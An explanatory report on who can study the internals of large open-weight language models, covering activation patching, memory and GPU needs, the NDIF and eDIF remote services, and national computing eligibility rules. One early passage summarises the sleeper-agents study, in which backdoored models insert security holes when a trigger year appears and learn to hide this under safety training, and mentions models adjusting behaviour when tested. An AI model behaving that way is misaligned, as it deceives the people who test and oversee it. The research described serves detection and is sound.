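# Who can study the internals of large AI models when research computing is restricted by country

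## What does it take to look inside a large model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer obtained by training the program on huge amounts of text. When someone types a question, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new lists from the old ones. The numbers in these lists, called activations, change with each question, while the weights stay the same. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its weights and activations.

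Anyone can download the weights of many large models, including some that come close to the best in the world, but few researchers own the hardware needed to run them. National research programmes lend this hardware, cloud companies rent it out on their own terms, and governments restrict its export, often with different rules for different countries. So the country a researcher works in can determine which models they can study, even when the weights are free. How much these limits matter depends on what the work involves.

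### Changing an activation

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small example of the basic method. They use Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released, and two unfinished sentences, one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre, that both end with "in the city of". The model normally completes the Louvre sentence with "Paris". The researchers run both sentences through the model and, at the sixth of its 32 layers, read the activations at the last token of "Colosseum", a list of 4,096 numbers. They copy these over the activations at the last token of "Louvre" and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome".

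The text of the Louvre sentence never changed, so the copied numbers must contain information the model uses to name the city. This is causal evidence because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention, and this kind is called activation patching. In an even smaller intervention from the same paper, setting three activations in a later layer to 10 makes the model reverse its meaning and produce "lie" instead of "truth".

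Both experiments need white-box access, which lets a researcher read and change the model's internals. A commercial chat service normally gives black-box access, where the customer sees only inputs and outputs.

### What outputs leave open

Most safety testing is black-box: testers write prompts and grade the answers, which is quick and cheap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November, calls such tests essential in practice but explains where they fall short. Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, one by using a sound general rule and the other by using a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may have seen the test questions in training. It may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

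In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour, and training on hostile prompts often taught the models to hide it better. A tester who never typed "2024" would have seen a safe model. MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the activations of such models. The classifier scored above 99% at predicting whether the hidden behaviour would trigger, where guessing would score 50%.

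That result is strong, but the experimenters had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for and could produce labelled examples of it. Someone examining an ordinary model for an unknown fault has neither advantage.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot do the task for which internal analysis is most needed, which is showing that a model lacks some capability. Tests on outputs cannot do it either, because they can only confirm that a capability is present. Internal methods explain a fraction of what a model computes, and a search that finds no mechanism for deception covers only the parts searched. Later work can also show that an explanation was incomplete. Between 2023 and 2025, three successive teams explained how small networks learn a type of algebra, and each later team found gaps in the earlier accounts. Knowing where a model computes something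 also does not guarantee that an edit there will control it.

In a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents that had only transcripts. Barez and colleagues conclude that the link between understanding models and making them safer is largely untested. White-box access lets researchers study questions that they cannot settle from outputs, but it does not yet let anyone certify a model as safe. Arguments about who should have access need to take this limited benefit into account.

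### Getting the weights

Most frontier models, the most capable in existence, are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and sells access to a service. Outside researchers cannot repeat the Louvre experiment on a closed model, however much hardware they have. They therefore work on open-weight models, whose weights the public can download, and treat them as stand-ins for the closed ones.

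The practice rests on two assumptions. The first is that open models are about as capable as closed ones, and the evidence mostly supports this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about four months. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places in an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's tests. Three closed models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5, also closed, scored higher than Kimi, at 58.

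The other assumption, that what holds inside one model holds inside another, has weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that separately trained models arrive at similar patterns of computation, but much less for the stronger idea that models represent information in the same form. A researcher can therefore learn from an open model what sort of mechanism to expect in a closed one, but checking whether a particular closed model contains it requires that model's weights.

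Open-weight models have grown very large. The leading one in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had 405 billion weights. In July 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. According to Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026), it overtook DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, as the largest yet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the "3T-class". Moonshot put that model's weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of model files, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In July another Chinese developer, MiniMax, was planning an open model with 2.7 trillion weights, according to Constantin's *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (2026).

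The largest recent European release, Mistral Large 4, is smaller, with 1 trillion parameters. At the end of October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company had published the model's weights.

### Fitting the model into memory

Large models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights must fit in the GPUs' own memory. The memory needed is the number of weights times the bytes each one occupies. The usual research format takes 2 bytes (16 bits) per weight, so Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, needs 810 GB. Two widely used research GPUs, Nvidia's A100 and H100, come with 80 GB each, so holding the model takes at least eleven of them.

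In practice a group would usually use sixteen processors, because servers commonly hold eight each and the run needs memory for activations and the researcher's own code as well as the weights. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone and the smallest number of 80 GB processors that could hold them.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 2 bytes per weight | 80 GB processors | Memory at half a byte per weight | 80 GB processors |
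|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 203 GB | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 40 | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The newest models are manageable only at lower precision. At half a byte (4 bits) per weight, Mistral Large 4 shrinks from 2,000 GB to 500 GB, which fits on a single server of eight 80 GB processors with some space to spare. At one byte per weight, it needs 1,000 GB and at least thirteen of these processors.

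Rounding the weights of a finished model to save memory produces a slightly different model, so a researcher who studies the rounded version has to check that the findings hold for the original. Kimi K3 avoids this problem because Moonshot AI trained it to work with 4-bit weights. *Kimi K3*, the model's public description, gives these as its native format, so the 4-bit file is the original model. The format's scaling factors add a few per cent to the memory required.

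Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 are "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, and so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion weights per token, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). This design greatly reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must be kept in memory.

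Studying a large model can take less hardware than published recommendations suggest. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for running Kimi K3, according to the technology site i-SCOOP. A company serving many customers at once has reason to use that many, but a research group running one batch of sentences can manage with fewer, especially on newer chips. Dell lists the model as compatible with its XE9780 server, which has eight Nvidia B300 processors with 288 GB of memory each. The total, about 2,300 GB, is enough to hold all of Kimi K3. Researchers who can only get older processors need at least three servers instead of one.

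Running a finished model for study takes far fewer processors than training it. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors for roughly two months. Even at full 2-byte precision, the finished model can run on four servers with a total of 32 processors, each with 80 GB of memory. That is under one per cent of the number used for training.

### Making the experiment work

Running an experiment on a large model takes technical skill as well as hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a laboratory with a few high-end processors can handle models of up to about 70 billion weights. Above that size, they see a sharp increase in both technical difficulty and cost.

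The difficulty comes from splitting the model up. When a model spans many processors, the software cuts each layer's weights into slices and gives every processor a slice. An activation that a researcher wants to read may then exist only in pieces on different processors. The researcher's code has to gather the pieces, make the change and send the result back to the processors before the next layer runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Louvre experiment takes about twenty-five lines of ordinary code. On a model spread across several machines, the same experiment requires someone who understands distributed computing, and many interpretability groups have no one who does.

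Barez and colleagues describe a further complication with mixture-of-experts models. An intervention in one layer may change which experts the model selects in later layers. If the answer then changes, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the altered activation caused this directly or through the switch of experts. The large number of possible routes also slows the search for the components behind a behaviour. A group could have Kimi K3 running on borrowed hardware and still lack a suitable method for studying it.

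### Which methods cost most

Once the model runs, the bill depends on the kind of experiment. From cheapest to most expensive, the common methods are these:

1. **Reading activations.** The researcher runs the model once on each text and records some of the numbers. Training a simple classifier on them, as in the sleeper-agent follow-up, adds almost nothing to the cost.
2. **Interventions.** Each change takes another run. One patch is cheap, but searching for the right place is not: trying all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B at ten tokens takes 1,260 runs.
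3. **Gradients.** A gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each internal number. Computing it means working backwards through the model after the forward run, which roughly triples the calculation and requires much more memory, because the activations of every layer have to stay available.
4. **Training sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of "features", only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers train it because single activations tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas a feature often matches one that a person can name.

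The steps are ordered by how much computing each use takes, but a step that takes more can sometimes reduce the total. For example, a single gradient calculation can estimate the effects of all 1,260 patches at once, so the researcher only needs to test the promising ones properly.

Sparse autoencoders come last on the list because they need activations from an enormous amount of text. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,384 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, saving one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes about 33 TB, and saving all 126 layers takes over 4,000 TB. Kimi K3 is seven times as large but has narrower layers, with 7,168 numbers per token, so one layer takes about 14 TB and all 93 take about 1,300 TB. A group can avoid the storage by recomputing the activations whenever it needs them, but this takes more processor time.

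The autoencoder is a sizeable network. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries for middle layers typically hold four to eight times as many features as the layer has numbers. At eight times, a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would have 131,072 features and 4.3 billion weights, over half the size of the model in the Louvre experiment.

Related methods that follow features from layer to layer need even more computing time. Barez and colleagues note that training one of them, a set of cross-layer transcoders, on a model of 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour). Two thousand GPU-hours would keep an eight-processor server busy for more than ten days, even though a model of this size fits on a single 80 GB processor. The main constraint is therefore processor time, whereas for a patching experiment on Kimi K3 it is getting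 enough memory in one place for perhaps an afternoon. Rules that limit total hours will therefore stop different research than rules that limit access to the best processors.

Some groups publish the sparse autoencoders they have trained, which saves others the expense of training their own. These are available for Google's Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, among others, and anyone can use them on modest equipment. This helps most with the small models that researchers with limited computing could already study.

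### How far research had fallen behind by 2024

If cost and difficulty kept researchers away from large models, the effect should be visible in what they published. To check this, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability and removed those without experiments of their own, such as tutorials and software reports. They also removed papers from before 2019 and papers that dealt only with closed models, custom-built models or models that don't use the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. This left 184 papers.

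For each paper, they identified the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that they rated at 40% or above, and this continued after much better open-weight models had come out. Only a small group of papers studied models scoring 70% or more. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

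Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that engineering and infrastructure held researchers back. That is plausible, but the count alone cannot establish it. Many researchers choose small models because experiments run faster and there are earlier results to compare with. The sample comes from the references of a single survey, and the scores of some older models are estimates based on models of similar size. The team was also proposing a solution, NDIF, a remote service through which researchers share large models. The finding that most published work concerned weak models looks solid, but it is much less certain how much of this was due to a lack of hardware.

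The count is a historical record that stops in 2024. MMLU no longer separates the best models, and the largest open model is now about seven times the size of the largest one then. At least the most demanding methods seem not to have caught up, judging by what Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026. In their advice on choosing a sparse autoencoder, they count any model above 10 billion weights as "large", and they judge that scaling cross-layer transcoders to frontier models remains intractable. Simpler experiments can be run on much larger models. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran a pilot programme on Llama 3.1 405B for early testers of their service, who did not need their own hardware to run the model.

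## How do shared remote services work, and whom do they admit?

The early testers ran Llama 3.1 405B on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). This service keeps large open-weight models loaded on a supercomputer in Illinois, and researchers run experiments on them over the internet. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for the project and described its goal as giving "U.S. researchers" a way to see the internal computations of large models.

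NDIF's engineers solve the technical problems of running large models, and many research groups use the same solutions. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), the project's director, David Bau, estimated that most academics cannot study models above about 100 billion weights without such help.

### From a laptop to the supercomputer

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library from the same team. To repeat the Louvre experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, a researcher with a laptop would write a few lines of code that name the model, supply the two sentences and specify which activations to copy. The setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF; without it, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine.

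NNsight downloads only an outline of the model from Hugging Face to the laptop, never the weights, so that the code can refer to the model's layers. Some developers make people apply for permission on Hugging Face before downloading a model, and anyone using such a model through NDIF needs that permission too.

Python normally runs each line of code as it reaches it. NNsight first collects the lines in a marked block and turns them into what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. It describes the experiment as a network of values (such as a list of activations) and operations (such as adding two lists). Arrows show which operation uses or produces each value. The model's own calculation has a graph of the same kind, and two types of arrow connect the two graphs. A "getter" takes a value from the model into the experiment, and a "setter" puts a result of the experiment back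 into the model. The Louvre experiment needs one getter, at "Colosseum", and one setter, at "Louvre".

In the paper's notation, an intervention is I = {C′, G, S}, where C′ is the experiment's own graph, G is the set of getters and S is the set of setters. The combined graph cannot contain a loop. Layer 20 depends on layer 6's output, so a researcher cannot copy an activation from layer 20 into layer 6 during a single run. They would have to save the value in one run and insert it in another.

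After NNsight has built the graph, the request goes through these steps:

1. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF's front-end server.
2. A router passes it to the lead machine for the chosen model. The model's weights already sit in memory, divided into slices across several processors.
3. The lead machine sends the whole graph to every slice. The processors run the model and carry out the researcher's operations between the model's own steps.
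4. The lead machine gathers the values that the researcher marked with `.save()` and puts them in storage. The laptop receives a notice and downloads them.

The graph is a small text file, so another group can rerun the experiment without rebuilding the original setup. Researchers can also check on their own machines that the sizes of their lists match before they send anything.

NNsight has gone through many versions since the paper. According to NDIF's page *nnsight*, users of version 0.8.4 (November 2026) still mark a block of code, add `remote=True` and save what they want to keep. They are also told to write their changes in the order the model will reach them. People who don't program can run some experiments in a browser with Workbench, NDIF's web application.

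### Why one shared copy costs less

Loading a model can take much longer than running an experiment on it. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NNsight on their own server, loading Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 seconds, while patching a batch of 32 sentences took a third of a second.

They then compared their own server with NDIF on a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. Loading time on their server grew almost in proportion to model size, but it was negligible on NDIF, which had loaded the models beforehand. Sending the request over the network added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size, and NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

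Sharing a model saves more by reducing idle processors than by cutting loading time, since a group that works with one model all day loads it only once. If ten groups each kept Llama 3.1 405B on sixteen 80 GB processors, they would occupy 160 processors, most of which would sit idle while people wrote code or studied results. A single shared copy needs only sixteen. The saving is smaller for heavy work, such as collecting activations from a billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, because the job keeps the processors busy for a long time and everyone else has to wait.

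Users can share a model only if one user's experiment cannot disturb another's. Garçon, an earlier internal system built by Anthropic, lets its researchers run any code inside a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe on a shared model, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. NDIF accepts graphs made of known operations, applies each user's changes only to that user's run, and leaves the shared weights unchanged.

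Petals, another alternative, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, so it does not depend on one institution's hardware. However, the researcher's code runs on their own computer, so each intervention sends activations across the network and back mid-run. In a test over a connection of about 60 MB per second, Petals and NDIF ran an unmodified model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

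### The models NDIF hosts

NDIF uses part of Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) of the University of Illinois. *Cracking open AI's black box*, NDIF's front page as of June 2026, lists one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six servers with four A40 processors each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the H200 server has 1,128 GB. An A40 has 48 GB, according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*, so each A40 server has 192 GB. That is enough for a model of 70 billion weights at 2 bytes per weight.

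The front page lists four models. It marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which in computing usually means loaded and ready. It marks Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, as "warm", which usually means that the service has to load them before use. The H200 server can't hold both of these larger models in memory at once, because their weights take up 810 GB and 671 GB. Their users therefore probably have to wait sometimes for a model to load, and groups that want different models have to take turns.

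DeepSeek R1 was the leading Chinese open-weight model when it came out in January 2025, but much larger ones have since overtaken it. NDIF's public pages name none of them. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, another version of NDIF's front page, includes Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B among its examples. NDIF also loads models on request and keeps the full list on a status page. The table compares the memory that some large models need with the 1,128 GB of the H200 server.

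| Model | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Fits on the H200 server? | Named on NDIF's pages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 810 GB | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 (as released) | 671 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | half | 500 GB | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | half | 800 GB | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 1,600 GB | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | half (as released) | 1,400 GB | No | No |

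NDIF could therefore host DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 4 bits per weight, but Kimi K3, even in its native format, is too big for NDIF's largest server. Two of Delta's eight H200 servers together would have enough memory for Kimi K3. NDIF would need a larger share of the supercomputer to use them, and its engineers would still have to make the model run across both servers.

### Who may use NDIF

NDIF's *The Fabric*, which was on the project's website without a date in December 2026, states that NNsight is available worldwide for use on one's own hardware. NSF-funded computing is for educational and research users "with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator". These users create an account through CILogin, which lets people sign in with their university credentials.

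Eligibility for NDIF depends on where people work and with whom, not on their citizenship. A Chinese doctoral student at a US university qualifies, while an American professor at a university in Kenya needs a collaborator in the United States. NDIF does not define "collaborator", so it is unclear whether a joint paper is necessary or an informal arrangement is enough.

Other descriptions of the rule differ. NDIF's *Get Started* invites readers to register for a free key and describes all the hosted models as "open for public use", with no mention of the United States. *Remote Execution*, from the documentation for lmprobe, a tool that can send jobs to NDIF, says the service "currently restricts access to US-based users", which would exclude foreign researchers even if they had a US partner. "Open for public use" may refer to the models' licences and not to the service, and the lmprobe documentation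 comes from an outside developer who had not fully tested the connection. NDIF's own statement about affiliation is the most specific of the three and the best guide to the policy, but it does not show how strictly NDIF checks new accounts.

The figures NDIF gives do not separate users by country, which would help to settle this. It counts more than 100 universities and laboratories, and more than 110 published papers by researchers "worldwide" who used NDIF or NNsight. The papers are a poor measure of who can access the hosted service, because anyone can use NNsight on their own processors. All eleven members of NDIF's external advisory board for 2025 work at US institutions.

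Under this rule, a researcher abroad who has no US partner, such as a student in Jakarta, can still install NNsight, download Llama 3.1 8B and develop an experiment on a single good processor. The same code would run on the 405-billion-weight version with hardly any changes, but the student is not eligible for an account on the service that hosts it. They would have to find about sixteen processors elsewhere or persuade someone in the United States to work with them. Finding a partner is easier for people who already have contacts there, through earlier study or a well-known supervisor.

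Nothing in the rule suggests a security motive. Anyone may download the models, and users never receive the weights through the service. The rule restricts access to hardware that American taxpayers fund, and many public computing programmes have similar conditions.

### The European pilot

NDIF publishes its server software as well as NNsight, so a university with suitable hardware can set up its own service. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, in southern Germany, did so in 2025. Its pilot of a European Deep Inference Fabric, or eDIF, ran from 12 May to 25 June as part of a master's programme, with advice from the NDIF team. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot.

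The organisers advertised by e-mail and on the chat platform Discord, received 29 applications and admitted 16 researchers, who worked in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. Applicants needed an affiliation in a European country, a focus on interpretability and an experiment that the hardware could handle. The geographical condition resembled NDIF's, but for Europe instead of the United States. British researchers took part, so it was not limited to the European Union, but none of the participants worked in central or eastern Europe outside Germany and Austria. The reason could be a lack of applicants, since Heithoff and colleagues do not break down the unsuccessful applications by country.

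The server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 processors with 48 GB of memory each, or 384 GB in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits per weight and 405 GB at 8 bits, so only a copy rounded to 4 bits would fit.

The main models that eDIF offered were much smaller:

| Model | Weights | Memory at 2 bytes per weight | Processors assigned | Memory of those processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 | 48 GB |
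| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 2 | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71 billion | 141 GB | 5 | 240 GB |

Together these models used all eight processors, although their weights would occupy only about 157 GB of the 384 GB of memory. Running a model takes some extra memory, but much of the rest was wasted because the software could not put two models on the same processor. For example, GPT-2 small needed only 0.25 GB but took up a processor with 48 GB.

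The two DeepSeek models are versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its far larger R1 model. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-weight one, so most of their work was on models that fit on a single processor. This suggests that a lack of hardware may not be the only reason interpretability researchers study small models. However, the pilot lasted just over six weeks, and people learning a new tool often start with something small. Models spread over several processors also crashed at times.

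Use grew from a few requests a day in mid-May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June. The server handled most requests, with some freezes and errors. Participants liked being able to work remotely, but downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes.

Such delays are easy to produce. A Llama model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token. Saving all of them at 2 bytes each for 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 131 GB. At 60 MB per second, the download takes 36 minutes. Researchers can avoid most of this by doing the calculation on the server and saving only the result, such as the change in one word's probability, but they must know in advance what they are looking for. People who want to explore the data need the full download, so a slow connection makes the service much less useful to them.

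Every participant who gave feedback on eDIF wanted access to continue, and the average rating for ease of use was 4.2 out of 5. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people responded. About half of the respondents estimated that eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%, which would fit a group of six. The responses show that some users found the service helpful, but there are too few to show how the typical participant felt.

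### Why ordinary supercomputers are a poor fit

Europe has public supercomputers far more powerful than the server in Ansbach, among them LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. On these machines, unlike the Ansbach server, a researcher requests a number of processors for a fixed time, and the job waits in a queue until they are free. When the time runs out, the job ends and the system gives the processors to someone else.

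Reserving GPUs for a fixed period suits a long calculation that needs no attention. An interpretability researcher tends to run an experiment for a few seconds, look at the result for twenty minutes and then try something else. Reserving sixteen GPUs for a four-hour session uses 64 GPU-hours, even if the experiments take five minutes in total. A shared service spares its users these reservations by keeping the model loaded all the time, but it can't stay online continuously if its own job has a time limit. Each time the job ends, everyone has to wait for a new one to start and load the weights again.

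The eDIF team ran into this when it tried its software on a computing cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen. The team used eight AMD processors with 192 GB of memory each, four times the Ansbach server's total, to run Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Most of the code needed only small changes to move from Nvidia to AMD processors. The cluster's rules caused more difficulty. NDIF's software relies on Docker, a program for packaging applications. Shared clusters commonly forbid Docker because it can give its users administrator rights, so the team had to rebuild parts of the system for a substitute with fewer features. It did not have time to finish the installation, and it found no way around the time limits.

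A supercomputing centre can remove that obstacle by reserving some servers permanently. NDIF appears to have such an arrangement, since it lists a fixed set of servers within Delta. Whether a country's researchers get such a service therefore depends on how its computing centres allocate their machines, as well as on how many processors they own.

### What became of eDIF

When the pilot ended, Ansbach confirmed that its server would remain available to selected users. The team was negotiating with Heilbronn University for access to a cluster of H200 processors, which could have brought a European service close to NDIF's size. It also planned to add more AMD hardware, user accounts with quotas, and smaller European models such as Salamandra from Barcelona and Teuken from Germany.

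The project was still active in June 2026, a year later, when the AI and Robot Law Research Centre at the University of Würzburg announced in *Research project* (2026) that it was working with eDIF on a tool for people who cannot program. Master's students at Ansbach were building a prototype that makes a model's internal concepts visible to specialists in other fields, and the centre was looking for volunteers to test it. A scientific paper was also planned. This design project is on the scale of the original pilot and adds no computing power. It is unclear whether the Heilbronn cluster ever joined eDIF, and the only European capacity the team had confirmed was the hardware in Ansbach.

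## Which researchers do national computing programmes admit?

Researchers who cannot use a shared service such as NDIF or eDIF can apply for time on a publicly funded supercomputer. The programmes that allocate this time usually review applications and award GPU-hours free of charge. Who benefits depends on where the researcher's institution is, where the people using the machine work, their nationality, the purpose of the research, and how much time one award provides.

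The table shows how these tests apply to programmes in three places. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and ACCESS distribute time on American machines. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British equivalent. The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC).

| Programme and date of rules | Institution | Where users work | Nationality | Purpose | Size of award |
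|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, September 2025 | In the US | Everyone through a US organisation | No general test; single machines may have one | AI research; interpretability is a named focus | No fixed limit (2024); 12 months |
| ACCESS, May 2026 | Lead's must be in the US | Lead in the US, collaborators anywhere | No general test; US restriction lists apply to collaborators abroad | Any field, with published results | Four tiers |
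| AIRR Gateway, October 2026 | In the UK | Lead employed in a UK organisation | None stated | AI projects that support government priorities | 10,000 GPU-hours, 3 months |
| AIRR Open Access, closed July 2026 | In the UK | Lead attached to a UK organisation | None stated | AI for science | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, 6 or 12 months |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, 2026 | In the EU or an associated country | Same area | None stated | Science that relies on AI models | Depends on the machine; 6 months |
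| EU gigafactories, January 2026 law | In the EU or an associated country | Same area | None for the EU's share | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

Several other countries have public research computing. Canada has the Digital Research Alliance, India the IndiaAI Mission, Japan the Fugaku and ABCI machines, and China its national supercomputing centres. South Africa has the Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, and Brazil has the Santos Dumont machine. The table does not cover their rules, but this does not mean that they turn interpretability researchers away.

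### The United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and combines computing time from federal agencies and companies. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains its rules as of September 2025. The project's lead and all other users must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States. They do not have to be US citizens unless a particular machine is restricted to citizens. For courses, teachers and students must also be in the country themselves.

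NAIRR's access rule is stricter than NDIF's. A professor in Nairobi who writes papers with someone at a US university could apply to NDIF, but on a NAIRR project only the co-author at the US university could log in.

Interpretability fits NAIRR better than it fits the other programmes. The first research focus area in Michael and Middelkoop's list covers methods that "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". An older list in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, which Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre still had online in July 2026, included AI safety but did not mention interpretability.

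The hardware is also suitable. Five of the federally supported systems together have 1,360 H100-class processors, and Delta, the supercomputer that hosts NDIF, contributes 400 A100s. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models as a service, which is less useful for studying model internals because it normally gives only black-box access.

An applicant submits up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read, and receives an answer within three months. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave no upper limit on the computing a project could request. Michael and Middelkoop praise a sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours because it calculated the total from one measured training run. They criticise another request, for 18,000 node-hours on machines with four GPUs each (72,000 GPU-hours), because the total did not follow from the earlier experiments it cited.

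Reviewers also look for experience at a similar scale, which puts groups that have only worked on small models at a disadvantage. NAIRR added a Start-Up route for these groups. It offers a smaller, capped amount of computing on one system for up to three months, with a decision in two weeks. Groups can use it to measure what a larger experiment would need. The NAIRR Pilot still listed this route in March 2026, alongside its research, teaching and company-partnership routes.

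In September 2026 NSF made the pilot more permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports a five-year, $35 million award for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators. Neither Bruch nor NSF's own announcement mentions any change to eligibility, so the rules of September 2025 are the best guide to the current ones. The centre will build a new national portal and take over functions from the pilot, and NSF could revise the conditions when that happens.

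The older ACCESS programme distributes time on NSF-funded machines, including some that also serve NAIRR, but has different rules for foreign partners. As of May 2026, its policies require a project's lead to be a US-based researcher or educator, who may then open accounts for colleagues abroad. The lead must have a real part in the research and "may not simply serve as a proxy for a foreign researcher". A graduate student at a US university can lead one of the smaller projects under an adviser's guidance.

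Collaborators abroad must pass a second test, which has nothing to do with who pays. They must not appear on any of five US government lists:

- the countries it designates as state sponsors of terrorism;
- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply;
- a 2021 executive order against investment in certain Chinese defence and surveillance companies;
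- a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies;
- a second Defense Department list, of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American research.

ACCESS does not specify whether the first of these applies to collaborators' citizenship or where they work. The centres that run the machines may add their own restrictions.

Researchers living in the United States also need an institutional affiliation. ACCESS excludes retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated people, even as members of someone else's project, and NAIRR requires an organisation and an institutional e-mail address. An independent researcher in California who studies open-weight models from home therefore has no more access to either programme than one in Jakarta.

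### The United Kingdom

AIRR offers time on two machines: Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors, and Zenith in Cambridge. In October 2026, AIRR began offering Zenith in place of an older machine, Dawn. The chipmaker AMD helped build Zenith, so code written for Nvidia processors may need some changes.

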